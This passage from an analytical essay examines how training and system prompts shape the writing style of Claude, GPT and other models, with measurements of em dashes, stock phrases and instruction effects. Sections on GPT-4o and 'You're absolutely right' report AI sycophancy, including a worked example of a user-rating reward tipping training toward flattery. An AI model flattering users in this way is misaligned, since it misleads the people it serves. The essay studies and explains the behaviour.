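Anthropic's writing about later models suggests that it doesn't want all of the style. Its prompting guide for Fable 5.1 uses the term "mannered prose", which Druck explains as metaphor and flourish in place of direct statements. The term fits "tasks wearing a question's clothes", and a company would be unlikely to use it for a style it was proud of. But Anthropic might have liked the style at first and changed its mind when users complained, so its present view is weak evidence of what it wanted when it trained Opus 4.7.

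Anthropic probably intended the directness but not most of the phrases. It is reasonable to call the style "semi-deliberate" in the sense that Anthropic released models whose style it could have noticed and perhaps corrected, but not in the sense that somebody there asked for goals that "bite".

### What changed in Opus 5.5

Researchers can test how much control developers have over a model's style by checking whether the next version drops a habit the developer wanted to remove, and how the rest of the style changed. Graphite, a digital marketing agency, made such a comparison in September 2026. Druck and two colleagues there collected 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT and had nine models write about the same topics, producing another 90,000 articles. After Anthropic released Opus 5.5, they added that model and compared all ten on 9,974 of the topics.

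Every model received the same prompt. Franzen reports that it did not ask for human-like writing or tell the models to avoid known habits. A new system prompt in the Claude apps therefore can't explain the changes. Graphite counted a word, short phrase or pattern with gaps as a "tell" if the model used it at least twice as often as the human writers and it appeared often enough overall. The firm sells marketing services and has a commercial interest in the subject, but it has published the articles and the lists of tells, so others can check its counts.

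Arena, the site where people compare models, also measured Opus 5.5, using replies to its users' requests from August and September. IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026) gives the figures. The table combines both sets of results.

| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words, Graphite | 2.92 | 0.015 | −99% |
| Em dashes per 1,000 words, Arena | 15.2 | 0.8 | −95% |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words, Arena | 6.10 | 1.64 | −73% |
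| Words per sentence, Arena | 12.14 | 10.03 | −17% |
| Words per reply, Arena | 453 | 481 | +6% |
| Mannered-prose score, Graphite | 16.75 | 10.57 | −37% |
| Number of tells, Graphite | 2,666 | 2,548 | −4% |

The em dash nearly vanished in both collections, though the starting rates differed. Opus 5 used it about five times as often in Arena's replies as in Graphite's articles, where its rate was already close to the human rate. Someone who looked only at the articles would have concluded that Opus 5 didn't overuse em dashes.

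The remaining tells are mostly less well known. Druck found that Opus 5.5 used "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers did and "adds another layer" 27 times as often. It also kept a version of the "not X but Y" pattern, using "rather than simply" at 32 times the human rate. From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, "can help you" became eight times as common and "is genuinely" became 26 times rarer. Franzen reports a twelvefold rise for "is especially helpful".

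A count of tells is also a poor guide to readability. Graphite found 3,746 tells in Opus 4, 3,059 in Opus 4.6 and 2,666 in Opus 5. By this measure, Claude's writing improved steadily, even when users say it became hard to follow. A label that a model invents for one coding session and never explains would not appear in enough articles to count as a tell.

The mannered-prose score, which is closer to what users complain about, fell by more than a third but is still about 1.6 times that of the human articles. Graphite had Claude Opus 5 score the articles on 1,000 of the topics, so the figure depends on ratings from a model that writes mannered prose itself. People could check it by scoring a sample of the same articles.

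### Where the dashes went

When a model stops using one construction, it has to use another in its place. Suppose that at some point in a sentence a model would write an em dash 40% of the time, a full stop 30%, a comma 20% and a colon 10%. If training almost eliminates the dash and keeps the others in the same proportions, dividing their probabilities by 0.6 gives about 50% for the full stop, 33% for the comma and 17% for the colon. A model that already leaned towards short sentences would then write more of them.

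Arena's figures closely fit the idea that Opus 5.5 shortened its sentences by replacing em dashes and semicolons with full stops. Opus 5 averaged 12.14 words per sentence, or about 82 sentences per 1,000 words. Opus 5.5 wrote about 100, a rise of about 17. It also used 14.4 fewer em dashes and 4.5 fewer semicolons per 1,000 words, about 19 in all. Replacing nearly all of these with full stops would produce about the observed rise in the number of sentences.

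The match could be a coincidence. Writers often put a pair of em dashes around an aside, and they can't replace both with full stops. The users' requests probably also differed between the two models. A better test would have both models answer the same requests and compare the punctuation where their wording otherwise agrees. But the calculation shows that shorter sentences needn't come from a separate decision to make Claude terser. Arena counted the changes on 10 of 12 measures as improvements, yet cmart recognises Claude partly by its short, punchy sentences.

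### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic's Fable models are a clearer example of how improving one habit can leave readers no better off. An Anthropic employee, discussing the release of Fable 5.1 online, called its writing style a big improvement. The employee said it was much more natural, less stereotypically like Claude, and more reliable at following style instructions, and promised further work. But a passage quoted by a user, apparently from Anthropic's launch material, says that Fable 5.1 uses fewer stock phrases and less unexplained jargon than earlier Claude models, while its prose is sometimes denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks.

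Outside opinion was similar. *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities*, a review that collects users' reactions, reports that the writing is greatly improved but that some of Claude's phrases are "very much still there". One user suspected that Anthropic had merely blocked words like "load-bearing" without fixing the real problem, dense prose. That would fit the passage about longer sentences, though users who read a model's output for a few hours on release day have little to judge by.

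Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and promised clearer communication. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compared it with Fable 5.1 using AA-PersonalityBench, a set of 900 English questions. The test added no system prompt, so it measured the models' default manner. 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's answers were 43% shorter and that em dashes fell from 6.4 per answer to about one in every 20 answers.

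Shorter answers explain little of that drop. Fable 5.2's answers were 43% shorter, so at its predecessor's rate per word they would still have averaged 3.6 dashes each. They averaged 0.05, so the rate per word fell by nearly 99%.

Artificial Analysis also compared the models on personality traits. The scores are percentile ranks among all the models in the benchmark.

| Trait or index | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
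|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer first | 36 | 86 |
| Expresses itself directly | 60 | 86 |
| Richness of information | 96 | 47 |
| Density of information | 100 | 55 |

Artificial Analysis calculates each broad index, such as richness of information, by averaging standardised Elo scores for several traits and then ranking the models. Ranks can exaggerate or hide a change, depending on how close together the models' scores are. If the underlying scores follow a bell curve, Fable 5.2 fell by about 1.8 standard deviations in richness and rose by about 0.8 in directness.

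This is almost the reverse of the change that made Claude hard to read. Kernion blames the earlier style on prose that carries too much information for people, and Fable 5.2 puts less information into each answer and delivers the main point sooner. Yet when Artificial Analysis compared the two models for naturalness, it estimated that Fable 5.2 would win only 25% of the time. On the Elo scale, that is a deficit of

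400 × log₁₀(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 191 points.

Fable 5.1 therefore sounded more natural with 6.4 em dashes per answer than Fable 5.2 did with almost none. Evidently, either the dashes were not what made the older model's writing seem artificial, or Fable 5.2 acquired a trait that sounded worse. Fable 5.2's shorter answers may be the cause, because a reply cut to its main points can sound abrupt. Researchers could check this by comparing only pairs of answers of about the same length. If Fable 5.2 then won half the time, brevity would explain the result.

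The developer's goal also matters. Someone who asks a model for a fact may prefer a less natural response because it gives the fact first and takes less time to read. Anthropic promised clearer communication, and a naturalness score doesn't show whether it kept that promise.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's models also changed unevenly. Druck found that GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 95% less often than GPT-5, and Graphite's September study found that it used them 88% less often than the human writers did. Astra also used a group of well-known AI tells, such as "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than people did.

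The rest of Astra's vocabulary became less like that of human writers. Graphite compared how often each model and the human writers used every word. Franzen gives the resulting distance from the human articles as 0.101 for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.109 for Astra and 0.052 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Astra's mannered-prose score of 7.91 was lower than Claude's and close to the human articles' 6.65, so a model can evidently combine plain prose with an unusual vocabulary.

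Many individual tells also changed. Astra had about 3,700, slightly more than Sol, and only 45% of those found across the two models were common to both. If each model had about 3,700, the combined list would have N entries, of which 0.45N are shared, so

3,700 + 3,700 = N + 0.45N, and N ≈ 5,100.

The models would then share about 2,300 tells. About 1,400 of Sol's tells would be missing from Astra, which would have about as many new ones.

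Part of this turnover comes from Graphite's definition of a tell. A phrase that Sol used at 2.1 times the human rate and Astra at 1.9 times drops off the list, although its use hardly changed. The definition can't explain the larger shifts. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Nobody outside OpenAI had complained loudly about either phrase, so the company probably didn't plan these changes one by one.

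Astra also kept the "not X but Y" correction, which OpenAI would like to reduce. The correction is harder to penalise than the em dash, a single character that a program can count, because it takes many forms. Some of them are useful, so a simple penalty would also remove sentences that a good writer would keep.

### From a changed output to its cause

Several companies' models largely stopped using em dashes within about a year, after readers had begun treating the mark as proof of AI writing. 爱范儿 notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly uses it either. Readers' complaints are the most likely common cause, since better reasoning or more knowledge wouldn't obviously make a model avoid one punctuation mark. Druck told Franzen that developers probably test for particular signs of AI writing and try to remove them, but called this a guess.

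In Graphite's articles, Opus 5 already used dashes at close to the human rate, and Opus 5.5 used them nearly 200 times less often (2.92 / 0.015). This looks more like the result of a penalty on the dash, or a filter that removed every example containing one, than of simply fine-tuning on more human prose. If Anthropic had done only that, Opus 5.5 should have stayed near the human rate.

A penalty would not have to be large. If each dash costs c points of reward and the usual penalty β applies, then

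new odds of a dash = old odds × exp(−c / β).

Cutting the odds of a dash by a factor of 195 takes c / β = log 195, or about 5.3, so with β = 0.1, a deduction of about half a point per dash would be enough. Filtering dashes out of the training examples, without any penalty, would also fit the published rates, since a model that imitates examples with no dashes learns to use almost none.

The other changes are harder to trace. "Is genuinely" may have become rare in Opus 5.5 because Anthropic penalised "genuinely", rewrote its fine-tuning examples, or used a different model to generate them. "Can help you" may have become common because new rewards for clear explanations happened to favour sentences about how something helps the reader, or because somebody added a batch of examples for another purpose. Anthropic has not explained which changes in training produced the new style of Opus 5.5 or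 the sudden loss of dashes in Fable 5.2.

Kernion's statement that Anthropic struck a better balance in Opus 5.5 is evidence of the company's aims, but it covers the whole model and doesn't identify which training step produced any one phrase. Anthropic could find out by repeating the post-training of Opus 5.5 with one change left out at a time and running each version on Graphite's topics. If leaving out a particular penalty brought the dashes back while "can help you" stayed common, the two changes in style would have separate causes. The comparison could use Graphite's prompt and articles, but only Anthropic can train the versions.

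## What system prompts set and what they leave unchanged

A company can also change how a finished model writes by editing its system prompt. Many of these prompts are public. Anthropic publishes dated versions for the Claude apps, and users have extracted others from Claude Code and ChatGPT. With the dates, readers can check whether an instruction that might have caused a style was in place when people began to complain about that style.

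### What the prompts ask for

Willison's *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025) describes the instructions Anthropic gave Claude in its apps in May 2025. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page with the prompts in English, has versions dated July 24, October 30 and November 9. Diffchecker's *Claude Code Output Style Diff* reproduces part of the Claude Code prompt from August 2025.

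The ChatGPT personality prompts discussed here come from an unofficial collection, Mintlify's *GPT-5.1 Personalities*. Its version of the Nerdy prompt contains sentences that OpenAI later published, so its versions of the other prompts are probably reliable too.

| Prompt | Length | Wording and layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 apps, May 2025 | Short answers to simple questions, thorough answers to complex ones | No opening praise for the question, no lists in casual conversation |
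| Claude Code, August 2025 | Fewer than four lines unless the user asks for detail | Direct and to the point |
| ChatGPT's Cynical personality, GPT-5.1 | No closing questions or hedges | Informal and free of jargon, no em dashes, never "say the word" |
| Opus 5 apps, July 2026 | Brief, with a high-level summary unless the user wants depth | No "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward" |
| Opus 5 apps, October 2026 | As in July | As in July, plus a ban on em-dash asides, "not X, but Y" and several other devices |

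The other devices on the October list are colons that set up a reveal, scare quotes around invented labels, and stock phrases such as "honest caveat". Much of the list reads like a description of Claudish. Anthropic wants Claude to write "the way a knowledgeable person would talk" and to prefer "short, direct sentences over compressed or clever phrasing". Anthropic added this guidance more than three months after releasing Opus 5, and the November version keeps it unchanged.

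Two instructions that could have encouraged Claudish were in use long before users named the style. The Opus 5 prompt allows Claude to illustrate explanations with metaphors, and so did the Claude 4 prompt a year earlier. Claude Code's prompt required very short answers in August 2025, and Mintlify's *Claude Code*, a copy from April 2026, still includes an instruction to keep them short and concise. These instructions could have contributed only if the newer models responded to them differently, which would be due to a change in the weights.

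ChatGPT's personalities show how much of a model's style a system prompt can set. For the same model, OpenAI asked for full, carefully considered sentences without slang in the Candid prompt, and for the voice of a bright, well-educated teenager in the Cynical prompt. But OpenAI banned "say the word", a phrase for offering further help, in both the Cynical and Nerdy prompts, which suggests that the model tended to use it with either personality.

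### What a prohibition implies

Willison compares system prompts to warning signs, which usually suggest that somebody once did what they forbid. Willison writes that a prompt can often serve as "a detailed list of all of the things the model used to do". The ban on "genuinely" and the October line against em-dash asides would have had little purpose if the weights didn't make both likely.

This inference assumes that the company wrote the line in response to the model's behaviour. Some evidence suggests that Anthropic works this way. The prompt for Claude 3.7 told the model to count letters one by one, because models often miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4, and when Willison tried the question on Claude Sonnet 4, it answered correctly both in the app and through the API.

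But companies also reuse lines from one model's prompt in another's. The ban on "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" was in the Opus 5 prompt on the day the model was released. It was not in the Fable 5 prompt, but Willison found the same sentence in the Fable 5.1 prompt at the start of September. The ban is therefore good evidence that some Claude model overused these words, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.1 did.

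The habit could also come from another instruction in the same prompt, in which Anthropic asks Claude to be brief. A model can shorten an answer by making fewer points or by using fewer words for each. If Opus 5 used fewer words per point, the October line against compressed phrasing might be correcting a side effect of that instruction.

*Prompting Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, explains why the company's own app instructs the model to be concise. The model's replies are longer by default than those of earlier Opus models, and lowering its effort setting reduces its thinking but doesn't reliably shorten its replies. Anthropic recommends that developers use an almost identical instruction and add a short reminder near the end of a long prompt.

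So the request counteracts a tendency to write at length, but it might still make each sentence denser. Clark and colleagues found many dense constructions in Opus 5 without the app's prompt, so the app's request can't be the only cause. However, their software supplied its own instructions.

*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models like Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It doesn't report any effect on style.

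Less than a month later, on August 20, the newsletter The Daily Claude (2026) called Opus 5's writing the top complaint in two online communities of Claude users. If Claude Code's instructions had been the main source of the style, removing most of them should have weakened it, unless the responsible lines were in the fifth that remained. One developer who complained said that Fable didn't have the problem, which also points to a difference between the models, though it is only one person's impression.

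Developers who write their own prompts seem to have had a similar problem with Fable 5. According to the blog desty, Anthropic's prompting guide for that model covers how to unpack its output when a long session leaves it too compressed for a person to read. Anthropic would have little reason to give this advice if the compression occurred only under its own prompts.

A ban can also backfire, because it has to mention what it forbids. Willison observes that models tend to talk about what is in their system prompts. OpenAI apparently knew this, since the leaked personality texts include an instruction to follow them without "repeating, referencing, echoing, or mirroring any of their wording".

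The October prompt for Opus 5 contains the kind of em-dash aside that it bans, in a sentence about export controls. Nobody has published a test of whether such examples weaken the ban. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* found the goblin ban twice in the same Codex prompt. The ban can't be the origin of the habit, because Arena saw the creatures in responses written without it.

### GPT-4o's flattery

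OpenAI used the system prompt as an emergency measure when GPT-4o began flattering people in April 2025, although training was largely the cause. The April 25 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback and memory, and a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

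An invented example shows how a useful extra reward can do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main reward and 0.5 higher on the thumbs-up reward. If the main reward counts for everything, training favours the frank answer. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer's advantage is

0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.02,

and training starts to favour flattery, even though the main reward still opposes it and still counts for more.

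OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI also found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse. The model receives these memories as text alongside the conversation, so they can change its tone even when the weights and the company's instructions stay the same.

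The company says that editing the prompt reduced the harm, but it gave no measurements and still went back to the earlier weights. A prompt can thus moderate a tone that came from training, so if a model's style changes after a prompt edit, that doesn't show that the old style came from the old prompt.

### A word limit in Claude Code

Anthropic's attempt to shorten Opus 4.7's output is the best-documented case of a style instruction with a downside. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt on April 16, 2026, the day it released the model. The line limited text between tool calls (the steps in which the model runs a command or edits a file) to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

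Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the limit. While investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limit on April 20. Anthropic says the line, combined with other prompt changes, hurt code quality. Two unrelated faults had also affected Claude Code that spring, so the limit accounts for only some of the complaints.

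Anthropic doesn't explain why fewer words led to worse work. Perhaps the remarks between steps also serve as notes, and a model that can write only 25 words has less to refer back to later. That would fit the idea that dense notes help a model on long tasks, though the evaluation didn't test this explanation.

The limit may also have made the prose more clipped while it lasted. A final report that has to cover eight points in 100 words has about 12 words for each, so the model must drop some points or compress them. Anyone who first tried Opus 4.7 in Claude Code during those four days saw the new weights and the word limit together, and could easily have mistaken an effect of the prompt for the model's own style. But the limit can't be the main cause of Claudish, because the complaints continued for months and extended to later models. The limit also applied to Opus 4.6, which many users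 remember as the last Claude model to write well.

Users can make the same mistake with their own prompts. In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, Gwern recalls someone who complained that the Claude 4 models couldn't suggest even simple corrections to blog posts. The cause was an old system prompt for ChatGPT.

### Telling a model to stop

Boggia measured how much one sentence in a prompt could reduce the "not X but Y" correction. Three Claude models of different sizes wrote 72 Italian texts in three genres, half of them with an instruction to write affirmatively and avoid the pattern. The table gives corrections per 10,000 words.

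| Genre | Without the instruction | With it | Reduction | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | About 14 |
| Argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | About 12 |
| Promotional texts | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | Not measured |

The first two reductions are statistically significant, but the third could easily be due to chance, since each figure is based on only 12 texts. Sonnet and Opus, the two larger models, never used the pattern when given the instruction, while Haiku, the smallest, used it about half as often as before. The same instruction therefore had different effects depending on the model's weights.

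These results may overstate the improvement because the instruction named nearly the same forms that the program counts. If a model switched from "not a course but a journey" to "more than a course, a journey", the program would record a success, though a reader might notice little difference.

Boggia also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by training a small add-on on 797 plainly worded answers. The rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words, well below the rate in human writing. The add-on's strength can be adjusted. At three quarters of full strength, the rate in argumentative essays was 12.3, close to the human rate, but at one quarter, the rate in promotional texts rose from 68.5 to 96.0. The instruction was tested on Claude, so this experiment can't show whether training would have worked better on that model.

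A third approach leaves both the weights and the original prompt alone. Boggia had the model write six drafts and kept the one with the fewest corrections, which reduced the overall rate from 59.9 to 20.9. Chance makes this possible. At 60 corrections per 10,000 words, a 300-word text contains 1.8 on average. If they occur at random, about 17% of drafts contain none (e^−1.8), and the chance that at least one of six drafts contains none is

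1 − (1 − 0.17)⁶ ≈ 0.67.

Asking for a second, affirmative version of each draft removed all the counted forms. A company could select or rewrite drafts before its app shows them, without telling anyone. Users would then see a style that neither the model's weights nor its system prompt fully explained.

#### Concise mode

In August 2026 Anthropic added a built-in Concise setting to Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Output styles*, Claude then states the result in its first sentence, leaves out the lead-in, step-by-step narration and closing recap, and answers simple questions in one to three sentences. Anthropic set no word limit this time and explicitly exempted error reports, failing tests, security warnings and confirmations of destructive actions.

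Anthropic describes the Concise style in terms of what Claude includes and in what order, so it may do little for a reader who can't understand the sentences that remain. The company also says that a style is only an instruction, which nothing enforces. It has published no measurements of how Concise affects length or clarity. The Daily Claude reports that several users doubted output styles could fix Opus 5's prose, and that one had tried styles, project prompts and standing instructions before pausing side projects.

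Reply length seems easy to change. Atomic Object's *Quit Blabbing, Claude Code! Shorter Answers with Output Styles* describes a style with a default of one to three lines, written shortly before Anthropic released a similar one. Its author estimates that Claude Code's replies then often had a third as many words, but the post gives no word counts.

#### Caveats that came back in new words

*Using Opus 5 Without Going Insane* (Svihla, 2026) describes a habit that was harder to suppress. Opus 5 ended nearly every answer with an extra paragraph that began "One thing worth noting" or something similar. Svihla put an instruction against caveats in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, but the model kept adding caveats in different words.

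A list of seven forbidden openings, together with a warning not to evade it by rephrasing, finally worked, "mostly". Svihla explained in the file that the ban covered any postscript the user hadn't asked for, whatever its wording. The leaked Nerdy prompt for ChatGPT is narrower. It forbids "say the word" but allows a closing offer of help, so the model can make the same offer in different words.

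Svihla estimates that the file gets Claude about 70% of the way to readable answers, and then tells Claude to simplify, usually two or three times. In one case, this cut an answer about why some tests ran only on Unix systems from about 130 words to 28, but changed its style much less. The shorter answer still included "Windows gets the CLI, not the worker", which is compressed and built on a contrast.

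This experience comes from one developer with one model, and Svihla didn't count how often the postscripts returned. Still, it suggests a weakness in tests that count only particular phrases. Anthropic advises developers that positive examples of the desired style tend to work better than instructions about what to avoid, but the October paragraph in the Opus 5 prompt consists mostly of such instructions.

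### "You're absolutely right" and the spinner words

While it works, Claude Code displays playful verbs such as "Flibbertigibbeting" or "Moonwalking". Jadhav reports that the program picks them at random from a fixed list of about 185, which users can replace with their own. The verbs don't depend on the model's weights or the system prompt.

Claude Code's habit of saying "You're absolutely right!" came from the model, and users had no setting to turn it off. The first bug report about the phrase came in July 2025, the technology news site The Register covered it in August, and by early September a website was counting how many times a day Claude Code said it. On September 29 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and announced that it had trained the model to be less sycophantic. By the new year people were complaining about other words instead. This is consistent with a change in the weights,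 though Jadhav acknowledges that the timing doesn't prove the new model ended the phrase.

The habit may have come from preference training. Jadhav recalls a 2023 finding by Anthropic researchers that raters tended to favour answers that agreed with them, and that models trained on those choices learned to agree. This explains a general readiness to agree better than the exact phrase, since "good point" would have pleased a rater too.

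Jadhav thinks that only a new model can remove a trained phrase, and that Claude doesn't follow rules against such phrases. One user counted the main example, "load-bearing", 0.5 times per 10,000 words in Opus 4.6 and 12.0 times in Opus 4.7, and people continued to report it in later models despite rules in their CLAUDE.md files. But Boggia's instruction reduced a trained habit by more than two thirds in two genres, and Svihla's list mostly worked. A prompt can evidently make a learned habit much rarer without removing it, and the complaints come from users who still see it.

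The phrase "Co-Authored-By: Claude" comes from both the Claude Code program and the model it runs. The program adds this credit to its records of code changes, and users can turn it off in the settings. Several users have reported that the model still writes the credit after they turn it off. The model could have learned to do so in training, or it could be copying earlier records in the same project.

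### Answers with and without a prompt

The effect of a prompt on a habit, for one model, is

prompt effect = (rate with the prompt) / (rate without it).

For Boggia's instruction in argumentative essays, this ratio is 17.2 / 56.9, or about 0.3. The effect of a new model is the corresponding ratio for two models under the same prompt. In Graphite's articles, going from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 multiplied the em-dash rate by 0.005. These figures show that a prompt and new weights can each change a style while the other stays fixed. They don't show that new weights always matter more than a prompt, because they concern different habits.

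Simply multiplying the two effects won't predict how a new model will write under an old prompt, because the same instruction can work better on one model than on another, as happened with Haiku and Opus. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* tells developers that their Opus 5 prompts should work well without changes and that the new model reports plainly on what it did and found. Anthropic thus presents the plainer reports as a feature of the model. Artificial Analysis used no system prompt when it found that Fable 5.2 had almost stopped using em dashes, so an app's instructions can't account for that drop.

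System prompts don't always improve a model's abilities. Willison gave Claude Sonnet 4 a modified riddle in which a surgeon, explicitly described as a boy's father, says he can't operate because the boy is his son. Asked how this was possible, the model answered that the boy must have two fathers, both with and without the app's system prompt. Willison then added the hint about altered puzzles from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 prompt, but the model still failed until he had nudged it several times. An instruction to write clearly may have a similar limit if the model can't identify which of its phrases readers will find obscure.

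Nobody has published a comparison of Opus 5 under its successive app prompts, but anyone with API access could make one, since Anthropic publishes the prompts and doesn't apply them to API requests. The researcher would send the same questions to Opus 5 with no system prompt, with the July prompt, with the October prompt, and with the October prompt minus its paragraph on plain writing. If sentences were denser with the July prompt than with no prompt, that would suggest that the request for brevity contributes to the style. If the October paragraph reduced em dashes and "not X, but Y" but left stacked nouns and odd verbs as common as before, it would be suppressing the devices it names without making the prose much plainer.

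The test would cover only the published core prompt, and it couldn't rule out that a surviving habit came from a style prompt Anthropic had used to generate training examples.
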